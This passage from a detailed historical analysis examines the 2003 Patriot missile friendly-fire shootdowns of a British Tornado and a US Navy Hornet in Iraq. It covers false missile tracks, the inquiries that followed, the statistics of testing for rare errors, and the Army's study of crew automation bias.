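The Board counted training, which stressed speed and trust in the system, as a contributory factor. It described this crew as fully trained, while FlightGlobal called them newly trained and The Times called them inexperienced. All three can be true, because the training had focused on generic threats rather than on Iraqi ones or on recognising false alarms. If the Board was right that a delay would probably have led to reclassification, a crew trained to wait and check again would have had a good chance of avoiding the shootdown. Later inquiries criticised Patriot training much more broadly.

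Whether they had time to wait is disputed. These are the published figures:

| Source | Time | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Defence | About one minute | Deciding whether to engage |
| FlightGlobal | Less than one minute | Deciding whether to engage |
| Hawley, 2007 | Less than ten seconds | "Engagement decision time lines" |
| The Cove | Three minutes | From ARM classification to destruction |

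In 2026 the policy group ARI exaggerated the shortest figure further, writing that the operator had less than ten seconds between detecting the target and impact. That can't be right, because the interceptor had to travel about 25 kilometres. Covering that distance in ten seconds would take an average speed of 2.5 kilometres per second, more than seven times the speed of sound, and Patriot missiles are not that fast. The crew also needed time to send the IFF challenge.

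Hawley's own wording is narrower and harder to dismiss, because he had read the inquiry documents. But he mentions the figure only in passing, in a sentence about ballistic missiles, without explaining it. He may have meant the time the crew took to decide, while the Board meant the time they had available.

The altitudes offer a rough check on the time between the label and the impact. The Tornado lost about 5,000 feet between the start of its descent and the impact. If the software applied the label near the start, as the Board's account implies, an interval of one minute means a descent rate of about 5,000 feet per minute, and three minutes means about 1,700. Both rates are plausible for a fast jet returning to base. Ten seconds would mean 30,000 feet per minute, which is a steep dive. So the interval was probably a minute or more, including the interceptor's flight.

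A sceptical Patriot crew with most of a minute could have challenged the track again and watched whether it turned or levelled off, which might have saved the aircraft. If the crew had only ten seconds, they could have done very little, and the Board's point about delay would be much weaker.

### A battery without its data link

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery, which had the voice and data links they lacked. According to McCarthy, commanders deliberately let the battery operate with a reduced air picture because the troops nearby needed protection from missiles. The previous day's engagement had shown that the threat was real.

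The Board considered it likely that a better picture of the airspace would have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a failed IFF. McCarthy doubts that the voice relay could have provided this picture, because it passed messages too slowly. A data link could have put other units' information on the display before the label appeared. But the Tornado was not answering anyone's IFF challenges, so someone would still have had to recognise it by other means, such as following it from take-off or matching it to a planned route. A working data link would probably have saved the aircraft, though less certainly than a working transponder.

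The crew may have had one clue even without any link. According to The Cove, the other Tornado in the pair had a working IFF. If the battery was tracking that aircraft too, the supposed missile was flying alongside a friendly jet. No published account establishes whether the crew could see both.

The missing equipment also contributed to other items on the Board's list. Batteries normally receive Mode 1 codes by data link, and the Board thought the lack of direct connections might explain why this battery had trouble getting them. McCarthy adds that the broken link made it harder to share information about local threats, which the crew could have used to narrow the ARM criteria.

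This makes the accident less improbable than a list of eight factors suggests. If three safeguards each fail independently one time in ten, all three fail together one time in 1,000. If one late shipment disables all three, they fail together as often as shipments are late. A battery arriving before some of its equipment is an ordinary event in a fast deployment, although Flight International quotes the Ministry as describing "unique circumstances".

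### The route back to base

ZG710 followed the published speeds and heights for a return to Ali Al Salem. Those procedures did not account for the locations of the Patriot batteries or the likely arcs of their missiles. The Board said only that the aircraft "might have taken a different route" if they had. A different route could well have prevented the shootdown, because the display showed the jet as a missile coming directly at the battery, and on another heading it would have looked less like one.

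Published accounts disagree about the Patriot battery's position. McCarthy places it near Camp Doha in Kuwait, The Times on the border with Iraq, and American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) inside Iraq. The Ministry's summary of the inquiry gives no location.

Two headquarters shared responsibility for preventing conflicts between aircraft and Patriot batteries. An American-led air operations centre in Saudi Arabia coordinated the airspace and had tactical control of all air defence, while the land commander at Camp Doha held operational command of the US Army's ground-based air defences. Although each headquarters had liaison staff, the Board found a breakdown in planning and communication, and called for closer coordination between airspace planners and those who ran operations.

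### The American and British findings

US Central Command, which ran the war, also investigated and concluded that a failure in the Tornado's transponder had caused Patriot to misidentify the aircraft, according to American Forces Press Service. It found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", following existing procedures and rules of engagement. Investigators found no negligence, and nobody was charged or disciplined.

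The British government released its findings the same day as that report, but with a different emphasis. In a written statement to Parliament, the junior defence minister Caplin (2004) said no single cause was to blame. He cited the transponder failure, but also the wide ARM criteria and rules of engagement that did not protect a friendly aircraft without working IFF.

The two accounts agree about what happened but differ over which safeguard should have prevented it. Each government had an interest in the answer, because the transponder was British while the criteria and the rules of engagement were American. Central Command had good reason to stress the transponder, but the British emphasis on the criteria and rules is more useful for preventing another loss. Some transponders will always fail in a large air campaign, and Mode 4 had performed poorly in exercises before the war. Repairing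 the Tornado's power supply would have saved that one aircraft, whereas narrower criteria or a more demanding self-defence rule would also have given some protection to the next jet that returned without a working transponder.

Neither side blamed the soldiers in the van. The Board agreed that they had complied with the rules, and Hawley later called the shot "a permissible self-defense engagement". If the crew did as they were told, responsibility lies with the people who set the criteria, wrote the rules and sent the battery into operation without its data link, but neither government publicly named those people.

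## False missile tracks and the Hornet shot down on 2 April 2003

### False missiles in Kuwait and Jordan

Weeks before the war began, Patriot crews in Kuwait were seeing false missile tracks on their displays. Robert Riggs, a reporter for the Dallas television station KTVT (CBS 11), travelled with the 5th Battalion, 52nd Air Defense Artillery, a Patriot unit from Fort Bliss. In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004) described an incident soon after his team arrived at Camp Virginia in February 2003. Soldiers in the battalion's operations centre were following the symbol for an incoming tactical ballistic missile (TBM) when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door and yelled at them not to shoot. The soldiers said they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. The Army's rules for embedded reporters prevented the team from reporting the problem at the time.

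More often, false missile tracks appeared when there was no aircraft at all. The Army called these tracks "spurious", and commanders and soldiers told Riggs they had never seen anything like them before Kuwait. One battalion officer wrote daily reports on the problem, which he said went to higher command. The battalion commander, Lieutenant Colonel Joe Fischetti, demanded an explanation from a Raytheon representative, but Riggs does not mention an answer. Raytheon's trainer on site said he could not make the system reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practise telling them from real missiles. His difficulty suggests that the fault may have arisen between batteries, because neither training on one battery nor the one-battery simulator tests of 2002 could have reproduced such a fault.

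The false tracks appeared hundreds of times before and during the invasion, according to DefenseTech's *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004), a summary of Riggs's later reporting. Soldiers trying to check a track with another battery often had only unreliable mobile phones. CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?*, a *60 Minutes* report, quotes an Army document that places spurious tactical ballistic missiles at "various Patriot locations throughout the theater". The computers usually corrected the mistake themselves. Neither report breaks the total down by battery or gives the duration of each track, so "hundreds" indicates the scale of the problem but not an error rate.

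An internal Army slide presentation shows that a battery in Jordan had the same trouble before the invasion. John Pike, who ran the research site GlobalSecurity.org, found the presentation on a Fort Bliss website in November 2003 and republished it before the Army deleted it. According to the slides Riggs quotes, nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait, and sharing the experience could have "minimized" the problem. The U.S. Army's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an information paper dated 19 September, reports that Patriot units in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan had not told each other about the anomalies they were seeing.

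A warning from Jordan might have done little for Fischetti's soldiers, who had discovered the false tracks themselves by February. It could have helped engineers more, because the same fault appearing in two countries suggests that a single bad radar was not the cause. It could also have helped pilots, since Riggs found that nobody had told coalition aircrews that Patriot was showing friendly aircraft as missiles.

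Patriot had mistakenly engaged friendly aircraft in earlier tests and exercises, although false missiles may have been new to the soldiers, as they said. According to CBS News, a 1996 Pentagon report described "very high 'fratricide' levels" in tests in the early 1990s. The military also confirmed friendly-fire problems in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. In one of them, a battery with simulated missiles would have shot down a whole formation of four F-16s. Philip Coyle, who oversaw Pentagon operational testing from 1994 to 2001, told CBS News that friendly fire had received less money and attention than hitting targets.

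Coyle's account supports Hawley's claim that operational tests had already exposed the danger. But CBS News does not say why the crews in those exercises engaged friendly aircraft. A failed transponder or a confused crew could have caused those engagements instead of a false missile track, so the exercises are weak evidence that anyone had seen this fault before 2003.

### How interference could produce a missile track

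The 32nd Army Air and Missile Defense Command, the Army headquarters responsible for Patriot in the war, offered a partial explanation in its history of the campaign, which the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* summarises. The command described "cluttered cyberspace", in which signals from the mass of electronic equipment interfered with one another and confused radars and radios. It thought this could have contributed to the loss of the American fighter and recommended a study of electromagnetic interference on the battlefield. Hawley was more definite in 2017 and attributed the false track in that engagement to radar interference.

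Neither account explains how interference could have produced a missile symbol. General radar principles suggest two possible ways, but these are not official findings.

In the first, there is no object. A radar finds distance by timing an echo: it multiplies the delay by the speed of light and halves the result, because the pulse travels out and back. Stray pulses from a neighbouring Patriot, mistaken for echoes, therefore give distances to nothing. Radars transmit in patterns, and if two patterns are slightly out of step, each stray pulse can arrive a little earlier than the last. Suppose the delay shrinks by ten microseconds every second. The apparent object then approaches at

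½ × (300,000,000 metres per second) × (0.00001 seconds per second) = 1,500 metres per second.

That is more than four times the speed of sound, too fast for a fighter but plausible for a ballistic missile. The apparent speed comes entirely from the difference in timing between two radars, not from a moving object. Designers can vary a radar's frequency and timing to prevent this, but there is no public measurement of how well Patriot's protections worked with many other Patriots nearby.

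The second way involves a real aircraft. If two radars report positions a kilometre apart for the same jet, and the computer joins the reports into one track, the jet can seem to jump a kilometre between updates. If the updates are a second apart, that adds 1,000 metres per second to its apparent speed. Joining the positions of two different jets could produce an even larger jump. Repeated updates should expose the mistake, which would fit the observation that most false tracks corrected themselves. But a crew that believes a missile is coming may not wait for them.

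Pike favoured something like this second explanation. He told Riggs that every radar was reporting a separate track and that the computer could not handle so much input. The U.S. Army information paper gives this some support, since it says units integrated Patriot battalions with one another and with other weapons "on the fly". In December 2004 the Army also announced software to improve the "correlation" of airborne objects, meaning the matching of tracks from different sensors, which suggests it was not fully satisfied with how well tracks were being matched.

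Crowding could also make friendly aircraft harder to identify. The Army's lessons-learned centre reported in a briefing that aircraft transponders had jammed in earlier tests and exercises when they received too many identification requests, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*. Adding air defence units to an area can therefore increase stray signals and reduce replies from friendly aircraft.

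Once the software classifies a track as ballistic, it can extend the arc backwards to a launch point and forwards to an impact point. The predicted impact point affects whether Patriot fires. A Central Command spokesperson said in Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* that six Iraqi missiles were not engaged because of where they were going to land. A false missile heading for empty desert was therefore fairly harmless, while one heading for a battery put its crew under pressure to shoot. A launch point in Iraq and an impact point on their own position would look like extra evidence to that crew, even though both are calculated from the same track and are wrong if its motion is wrong.

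Some of the early false tracks may instead have come from faulty hardware. According to the Arms Control Association, Patriot radars malfunctioned regularly in the harsh desert conditions until Raytheon engineers got them working properly two days before the invasion. The later ones are harder to explain this way, and Riggs's Army sources said false tracks were still appearing in exercises at Fort Bliss months after the war.

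### A launch at nothing, an F-16 and the standby order

About 12 hours before the Tornado was lost, a Patriot battery fired at a target that did not exist. According to air battle logs quoted by DefenseTech, the battery "auto engaged a spurious track. Missile fired before they could override." Space Command, which operated the missile-warning satellites, confirmed that the track was spurious.

Twelve hours was too short to correct the software, but long enough to radio an order stopping automatic launches. Commanders took a step of that kind only after the Tornado was shot down. Such an order might not have saved the British jet, because the Patriot crew launched manually at what they took for an anti-radiation missile. The log entry was a closer warning of the Hornet shootdown, since it described a false track, a battery in automatic mode and a launch that nobody had ordered.

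The launch at a false track is also missing from the usual totals. Hawley counted 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the war, nine against Iraqi missiles and two against friendly aircraft, which gives a fratricide rate of 18 per cent. The battery that fired at the false track may have belonged to one of America's allies, which supplied 13 of the 54 Patriot batteries in the theatre. If it was American, three of 12 engagements, or 25 per cent, were mistakes.

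Two or three days later, a US Air Force F-16 was flying south of Najaf when its warning equipment indicated that a radar was targeting it. The pilot believed the radar was Iraqi and fired a missile in self-defence, damaging the radar of the Patriot battery Riggs was then travelling with. Nobody was hurt. CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* dates the incident to 25 March, and the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* dates it to 24 March.

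According to Government Executive, the crew had left the battery in automatic mode while they took cover, and the system misidentified the F-16 as hostile. If that is right, the pilot may have prevented a third shootdown, and a battery was running automatically with nobody at the consoles days after one automatic launch at a nonexistent target and the loss of a British jet. The lessons-learned centre later urged units to operate Patriot manually and to avoid leaving batteries to act autonomously.

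Joseph Cirincione, who had led a congressional investigation of Patriot's performance in the 1991 war, told CBS News that the Army should have stood the system down at this point. But on 20 March a battery had shot down an Iraqi missile over Kuwait, protecting an assembly area with 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters. The Army had no other defence against such an attack, and switching Patriot off would have exposed far more people than the false tracks had endangered so far.

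Commanders chose a compromise. After the Tornado was lost, Hawley writes, they had batteries put their launchers on standby, apparently because they wanted a second look at each target before Patriot could fire. The batteries stayed in automatic mode. In effect, a launch against a ballistic missile now required two conditions:

*the software has selected the target for engagement* AND *a launcher is ready*

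With every launcher on standby, the second condition was not met and nothing could fire. But if the software had already selected a target, an order returning a launcher to ready status would meet both conditions, and the system would fire without further instruction. In semi-automatic mode, someone would still have had to authorise the launch. The compromise kept the faster response of automatic mode, but everyone in the chain of command had to remember which mode the batteries were in.

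### The loss of Nathan White

Lieutenant Nathan White, a 30-year-old Navy pilot, flew a single-seat F/A-18C Hornet from the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. He knew about the Tornado shootdown, and in his last email to his mother he wrote of "steering clear of the Patriot batteries". His father, Dennis White, a former Air Force pilot, said news of that shootdown was the only warning the Navy pilots received.

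On the night of 2 April, White and his flight lead, in a second Hornet, had finished a mission near Karbala, about 50 miles south of Baghdad, and were climbing towards the ship. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident McDonnell Douglas F/A-18C Hornet 164974, Thursday 3 April 2003*, a user-contributed entry, gives the time as 00:45 on 3 April in Iraq. It was still 2 April in UTC, so the two reported dates can both be correct.

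American troops were advancing through the Karbala Gap, a narrow approach to Baghdad. Before the war, intelligence officers had told the 5-52 battalion to expect heavy chemical missile attacks there. The battalion's Echo Battery had been the first Patriot unit to enter Iraq and had orders to protect a helicopter base near Najaf.

US Central Command released a summary of its investigation on 10 December 2004. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that one Patriot battery mistook White's jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion's command post, the Information and Coordination Central (ICC), which then designated the jet's flight path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the fighting detected the jet and made the same mistake. Its crew concluded that the missile was heading for them and the unit they were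 defending. According to the reports, operators at all three posts became "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

Riggs had left the battery by then and relied on unnamed Army sources, who identified it as Echo. They said its display showed a highly credible missile symbol, unlike any earlier false track. It indicated that several batteries were tracking the missile, that it had been launched from Iraq and that it would land on Echo's position.

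Their confidence would have been reasonable if the batteries had detected tracks independently. Suppose false missile tracks outnumber real ones by ten to one, and that a second battery always confirms a real missile but confirms a false one only one time in 100. Then a confirmed track is real about 91 per cent of the time. If both batteries suffer from the same interference, or exchange tracks over the same data link, the second might confirm half of the false tracks, and a confirmed track would be real only about 17 per cent of the time. The crews had no way to know which case applied, and their equipment presented agreement between batteries as corroboration either way.

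The most important difference between the accounts is over the order the command post gave next. According to the Post's report of the summary, it ordered the launch of two missiles. In Hawley's account, the tactical director there said "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning that the battery should prepare to fire but not fire yet. He either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles or forgot it under pressure, and the first available launcher fired.

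Riggs reported much the same sequence in February 2004, long before Hawley published his account. In Riggs's report, an officer in the ICC ordered Echo to bring its launchers up, which led to an automated launch of two missiles. The two accounts, one of them informed by the inquiry documents, suggest that the launch was more likely unintended than deliberate. Central Command's version may be a shortened description of an order that had the effect of a launch command.

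According to Riggs's sources, Echo's crew could have pressed a tab for more data on the track, which would have shown whether the target was moving at missile or aircraft speed. The interceptors launched before anyone checked.

White saw the missiles coming and radioed his lead pilot. Navy officials told his father that he turned, the missiles turned with him, and it was over in probably about four seconds. The impact sheared off the cockpit, and the jet fell into a lake west of Karbala. Searchers found White's body ten days later. The Patriot displays showed the supposed missile as destroyed, and the crews celebrated. Hawley has never believed the crews knew for certain that they had hit an aircraft.

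### What the batteries were tracking

Hawley wrote in 2007 that Patriot had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In 2017 he wrote instead that the track was false and that the jet "was simply in the wrong place at the wrong time". In his view, the PAC-3 interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist, found White's Hornet and homed in on it.

Central Command's finding points instead to a real aircraft under a wrong label, a fault that even a one-battery test might have revealed.

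Hawley's version explains how a fighter could appear to move like a ballistic missile, which Central Command's summary does not. It also fits White's last radio call, because an interceptor following only a false ballistic arc would not be expected to turn with him, whereas one whose seeker had locked on to the jet would. But it requires the false track to have led the interceptor close to the jet by coincidence. If a false track appears at random over an area 100 kilometres square, and the seeker can pick up an aircraft only within two kilometres of the place the ground radar sends it, a particular jet would be within reach about one time in 800, even ignoring altitude. More aircraft would raise the odds, but very few launches at false tracks are known.

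Riggs's sources described two other details that suggest the software was relabelling tracks of real aircraft. The ICC display showed one missile and one unknown target while two Hornets were flying together. Later, the symbol for the second Hornet changed from an unknown target to a missile.

The two versions are easier to reconcile if the track began with White's aircraft but interference or a bad match between radars gave it the wrong motion. The track would then be false even though part of it came from a real aircraft. The batteries would have detected the Hornet, as Central Command found, and the ground radar would have sent the interceptor close enough for its seeker to find the jet. This explanation best fits the public evidence, but it remains an inference.

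Recordings from the battery might have settled the matter, but according to Riggs, none of the electronic data recorders in the 5-52 battalion were working. Soldiers had often complained to his team that the recorders broke down and that spares were scarce. Investigators therefore had to rely heavily on memories of a few seconds at night, and engineers had no recording from the battalion to replay through a simulator. A working recorder would not have saved White, but the Army had been seeing unexplained tracks for weeks, and recordings of them could have helped find the cause.

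Riggs's unnamed sources also deserve some caution. They told him that the British Tornado had appeared as a cruise missile, but elsewhere in the same report he writes that both jets appeared as ballistic missiles. The British inquiry established that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Riggs's descriptions of what he saw in Kuwait are stronger evidence than his reconstruction of an engagement he did not witness.

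### The second Hornet and the end of Patriot's authority to fire

White's lead pilot nearly died the same way. About 100 miles south of Echo, the crew of Alpha Battery saw the second Hornet reclassified as a ballistic missile on their display. They had orders to launch, according to Riggs's sources. But they were further from the supposed missile than Echo and had more time, and their officers waited to examine the flight data and did not fire.

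Alpha's decision not to fire shows that a crew could catch this kind of error with the equipment it already had. Distance also mattered a great deal, because Echo's crew believed the missile was about to land on them. If Alpha did have orders to launch, someone above the battery was willing to fire at the second track, which somewhat weakens Hawley's account of a command post that never intended to shoot, at least for the second Hornet.

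An Army board of inquiry blamed the tactical director. It found that he had enough evidence to abort the engagement after the launch and recommended a reprimand from a general. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. Alpha's example partly supports the board's finding that the evidence existed, but it does little to show whether anyone could have found and understood it while the interceptors were in flight. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted and took 20 months to release its findings. The Washington Post noted that the summary did not explain how the operators had mistaken a plane for a faster missile.

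The next day Echo's display showed 15 ballistic missiles at once, and the battery lost contact with the ICC. Riggs's sources said this gave the battery authority to fire on its own, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did not fire. They later believed the tracks had been friendly aircraft. The soldiers had trained to trust Patriot without question, but they had learned to doubt it in a day, which probably prevented further deaths. Not firing could have been fatal if any of the 15 missiles had been real.

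The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, then barred them from firing at anything, even in self-defence, without specific permission from its controlling authority. If Riggs's sources are right about Echo's authority on the day after White's death, the order was not immediate.

The case for the restriction was strong because coalition flights far outnumbered Iraqi missiles. Coalition aircraft flew more than 41,000 sorties, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004), while Iraq fired at least 23 ballistic and cruise missiles, or about one for every 1,800 sorties. If Patriot had mislabelled only one sortie in 1,000, it would have reported 41 false missiles, more than Iraq fired. Many of those flights never came near a battery, but even with them excluded, sorties would far outnumber missiles. Coyle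 had argued in the Los Angeles Times that crews who could not tell a missile from an aeroplane needed much more restrictive rules of engagement.

Once the Air Force had to approve every Patriot shot, the batteries could no longer reliably do their main job of stopping ballistic missiles. Crews had only about 90 seconds to detect and engage a short-range missile such as Iraq's FROG-7, which left little time to ask another service for permission. Hawley writes that the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight. The batteries launched nothing more during the war, and luckily Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. The Air Force still held this authority when Hawley published his account in 2017.

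## What the inquiries of 2003 to 2005 concluded

US Central Command, the Army and the Air Force investigated the Patriot friendly-fire shootdowns but released little beyond short summaries. Most of what outsiders know about the system's general faults comes from two broader reviews, a Defense Science Board study of Patriot's performance in the whole war and an Army Research Laboratory study of how crews came to trust the system so much.

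The Army's lessons-learned centre had outlined the problems before either review began, in a briefing that Government Executive reported on in July 2003. The centre wrote that units in earlier exercises and tests in the region had positively identified too few aircraft, and that some units lacked continuous access to the shared air picture. It also wrote that Patriot officers had trained mainly to counter ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of their other skills had "atrophied".

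### The Defense Science Board's verdict

Michael Wynne, then the Pentagon's acting head of acquisition, commissioned the Defense Science Board's task force in June 2003, according to SpaceNews. The task force worked from August 2003 to June 2004 and heard about 40 briefings. The Board posted its public summary, dated January 2005, online in early March (Defense Science Board, 2005). The full report is classified.

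The task force judged Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was assigned to defend. Other sensors observed eight engagements well enough for the task force to count them as successes. The task force considered the ninth a probable success.

The use of other sensors makes this verdict more credible than the Army's claims after the 1991 war. The Army first said Patriot had intercepted 45 of 47 Scuds and later cut the number to 24, while a congressional study found good evidence for four at most, the Los Angeles Times reported. But the 2003 verdict leaves out the missiles Patriot did not engage. Iraq fired at least 14 of these, and the Army gave no official explanation for nine of them, according to the Arms Control Association. Patriot shot down no cruise missiles.

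On friendly fire, the task force wrote that investigators often had too little data to establish exact causes. It nevertheless identified three shortfalls.

The task force found that Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly", as it had in training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had mustered the support to fix it. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes an explanation from Philip Coyle, the Pentagon's former test director, that officials had not given identification the importance they gave expensive, highly visible weapons.

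The task force did not say publicly whether the transponders on the aircraft or the interrogators on the ground had performed badly. SpaceNews took the criticism to mean the equipment on the aircraft, while Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, a study of software's role in military accidents, blamed Raytheon's technology. In the Tornado's case, the British inquiry traced the failure to reply to the aircraft.

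The next shortfall was in situational awareness, or each unit's understanding of what was flying around it. The task force found that the links, track matching and overall design for sharing information among Patriot, the Air Force's radar planes and the Navy's Aegis ships were "simply not there", although planners tended to assume that these systems routinely shared data and matched tracks. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Rules may also have contributed. One of the briefings covered a ban on moving data in and out of the theatre and the limits that Pentagon regulations placed on matching tracks.

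The third shortfall was in Patriot itself. The task force called the system's operating philosophy, procedures, displays and software "a poor match to the conditions" of the war. Patriot operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained its crews to trust the software. That design suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were nine missile engagements among some 41,000 friendly sorties, and Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft. The task force put the ratio of sorties to engagements at 4,000 to one, though its figures give about 4,600 to one.

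It recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also recommended fixing Mode 4 and setting up safe return corridors for aircraft. More control helps only if operators have the time and information to use it, so the first recommendation depends partly on the other two. Coyle told SpaceNews that operators could probably have more say without slowing decisions too much.

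### The claim about test scenarios

The task force's public summary does not describe the pre-war test scenarios. These findings might suggest that the scenarios left out the coalition air traffic and the radio and radar emitters that crowded the battlefield in Iraq, but the summary does not say so. The classified report could make that claim, but there is no public evidence that it does. None of the listed briefing titles mentions the Pentagon's test office or the 2002 operational test. The closest is a briefing on the work of a joint team that evaluated combat identification.

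The closest published statement comes from John Pike of GlobalSecurity.org, in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). Pike said the Army had used Patriot in ways it had not trained for, and "had never planned on having this many Patriot batteries operating together" so close to other radars. He was describing training and planning, not test scenarios. The article quotes him just after summarising the Board's findings, so a reader could easily attribute his point to the Board.

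Parts of the claim predate the Board's summary. In April 2003 the Los Angeles Times reported that independent experts, including Joseph Cirincione, believed nobody had fully tested the Patriot upgrades, although they were mostly concerned with the system's ability to hit missiles. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2004), published while the task force was still at work, presented the shootdowns as a case of complex electronics behaving unexpectedly in combat. The best evidence for part of the claim is the test office's disclosure that its 2002 simulator tests could examine only one battery at a time. The claim may combine these statements, but its exact origin is unknown.

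### Rare errors among millions of observations

The task force did make a numerical argument that bears on testing. With about 41,000 coalition flights and 60 Patriot fire units, it reasoned, there could have been millions of observations of friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely failure could cause a shootdown. The simplest calculation is:

41,000 flights × 60 fire units = 2,460,000 observations

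This assumes that every battery saw every flight once. The batteries were spread over eight countries, so most flights passed only a few of them. If the average flight passed three, the total would be 123,000. But a battery updates each track many times, and every update is another chance for the software to misclassify it. The number of batteries is also uncertain. The task force's own breakdown adds up to as many as 62, while the U.S. Army counted 54. "Millions" is therefore a rough indication of scale.

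Some invented numbers show why this matters for testing. Suppose Patriot makes one fatal error per million observations of friendly aircraft, and the war produces two million observations. The expected number of fatal errors is

2,000,000 × 0.000001 = 2.

Now suppose that before the war, testers run 1,000 friendly tracks past the system and count each as one observation. The chance that they see no error is

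(1 − 0.000001)^1,000 ≈ 0.999, or 99.9 per cent.

The system would almost certainly pass a test of 1,000 tracks and then shoot down two friendly aircraft. Misclassifying none of the 1,000 tracks would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the error rate is below about three per thousand. At three per thousand, two million observations would produce 6,000 errors.

To show with the same confidence that the rate is no higher than one per million, testers would need enough error-free observations, *n*, to satisfy

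(1 − 0.000001)^*n* ≤ 0.05,

which gives an *n* of about three million. A simulator handling 100 friendly tracks an hour, day and night, would need more than three years.

This seemingly good defence of the testers depends on two assumptions that are unrealistic for Patriot, namely that every observation carries the same risk and that errors are independent.

Most friendly jets are in little danger because they answer the identification challenge and don't fly like a missile. Suppose one observation in 10,000 involves a jet with a dead transponder descending towards a battery, and the software causes a fatal error in one in 100 of those cases. The average is still one error per million observations. But testers who knew about the dangerous combination could stage it, and would need only 300 passes, rather than three million random observations, for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one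 error. Failed identification replies were a known problem before the war, so the rarity of shootdowns is a weak excuse for missing the kind of error that killed the Tornado's crew.

Errors that are not independent cause a different problem. If two batteries each mislabelled a given jet one time in a million, independently, both would do so one time in a trillion. But two batteries and a command post all mistook Nathan White's Hornet for the same missile. They may have shared a cause, such as interference, and they certainly shared reports. Multiplying their separate error rates would wrongly make such an accident look practically impossible.

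Errors with a shared cause also occur in clusters. If interference produces false tracks only when several batteries operate close together, three million observations without a false track from one isolated battery provide no evidence about how six batteries would perform near each other.

The one-in-a-million rate is also for shootdowns, and wrong labels were much more common. Crews reportedly saw hundreds of false missile tracks before and during the invasion. If there were 200 among two million observations, the rate was one per 10,000. A test with 1,000 observations under the same conditions would then have had about a 10 per cent chance of producing at least one false track, and a test with 30,000 would have had about a 95 per cent chance. Testers could have learned much more from the same number of tracks by looking for wrong labels instead of waiting for a simulated shootdown.

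### Two failure rates

How serious the two shootdowns look depends on the denominator. Hawley gets a rate of 18 per cent by dividing them by 11 American engagements. Dividing them by 41,000 sorties gives 0.005 per cent, or one shootdown per 20,500 sorties.

Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The 18 per cent figure is the share of Patriot's targets that were friendly, which matters to an officer deciding how far to trust a missile symbol. Pilots and air campaign planners need the sortie figure, which is the risk to an average flight. It understates the danger to pilots who flew near the batteries, because many of the 41,000 flights did not go near them.

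The first figure also depends on how many missiles Iraq fired, which doesn't affect how dangerous Patriot was to friendly aircraft. The same two shootdowns would have been 2 per cent of engagements if Iraq had fired ten times as many missiles and Patriot had engaged 90 of them, and 100 per cent if Iraq had fired none.

Eleven engagements are also too few for a precise rate. If they were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 2 to 52 per cent. The count itself is uncertain. Ding gives three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25 per cent, but in the third, an F-16 fired on a Patriot battery and Patriot launched nothing. One of the Board's briefings covered "Patriot Volleys 2-15", which implies at least 15 volleys, although several may have been aimed at the same target.

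Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss and its air defence school, considered the 18 per cent figure unacceptable and asked the Army Research Laboratory to find out what had caused it.

### The Patriot Vigilance study

Vane's first concern was the crews, in whom he saw a "lack of vigilance" and an "absolute trust in automation". In an email that Hawley later quoted, Vane described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The study took the name Patriot Vigilance from this concern.

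Other investigators had already reconstructed the two engagements, so Vane wanted to know how the air defence branch had reached a point where such incidents were almost inevitable. Hawley and his colleagues read the inquiry documents, conducted interviews, and watched crews train and operate, then briefed him in October 2004.

Their explanation begins long before the war, with what they called "undisciplined automation": designers automated functions, and users adopted them, without enough regard for the effect on human performance. This left operators with the tasks the software could not handle, and nobody worked out how to train them for those tasks or how reliable the crew and the machine would be together.

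The uncorrected classification errors made this worse, as did what the Army's board of inquiry called a "fascination with and blind faith in technology" among developers and users.

The Army board criticised the crews' training for emphasising "rote drills" over high-level judgement, and wrote that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) explains how crews could pass their evaluations and still be unready. The Army taught air battles much as it taught setting up a battery, as a series of tasks with a standard for each. A trainee could meet every standard and have little idea how to fight the battle as a whole. Inexperience in key positions added to the problem.

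The result was automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on an automated system's reports or recommendations. In the researchers' terms, a crew has "positive human control" only if its members consciously work through the evidence to decide whether to fire. Pressing the button just because of what the display shows does not qualify. The crew that fired on the Tornado launched by hand, but how much positive control they had is debatable, since they had little to go on besides the software's label and an unanswered challenge.

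The team recommended that the Army redesign operators' roles so that soldiers, not the software, made the final decision to fire, and that it reconsider how much expertise the job required. Hawley and colleagues cite the psychologist Donald Norman's estimate that reaching the lowest level of expertise in any complex activity takes at least 5,000 hours of practice.

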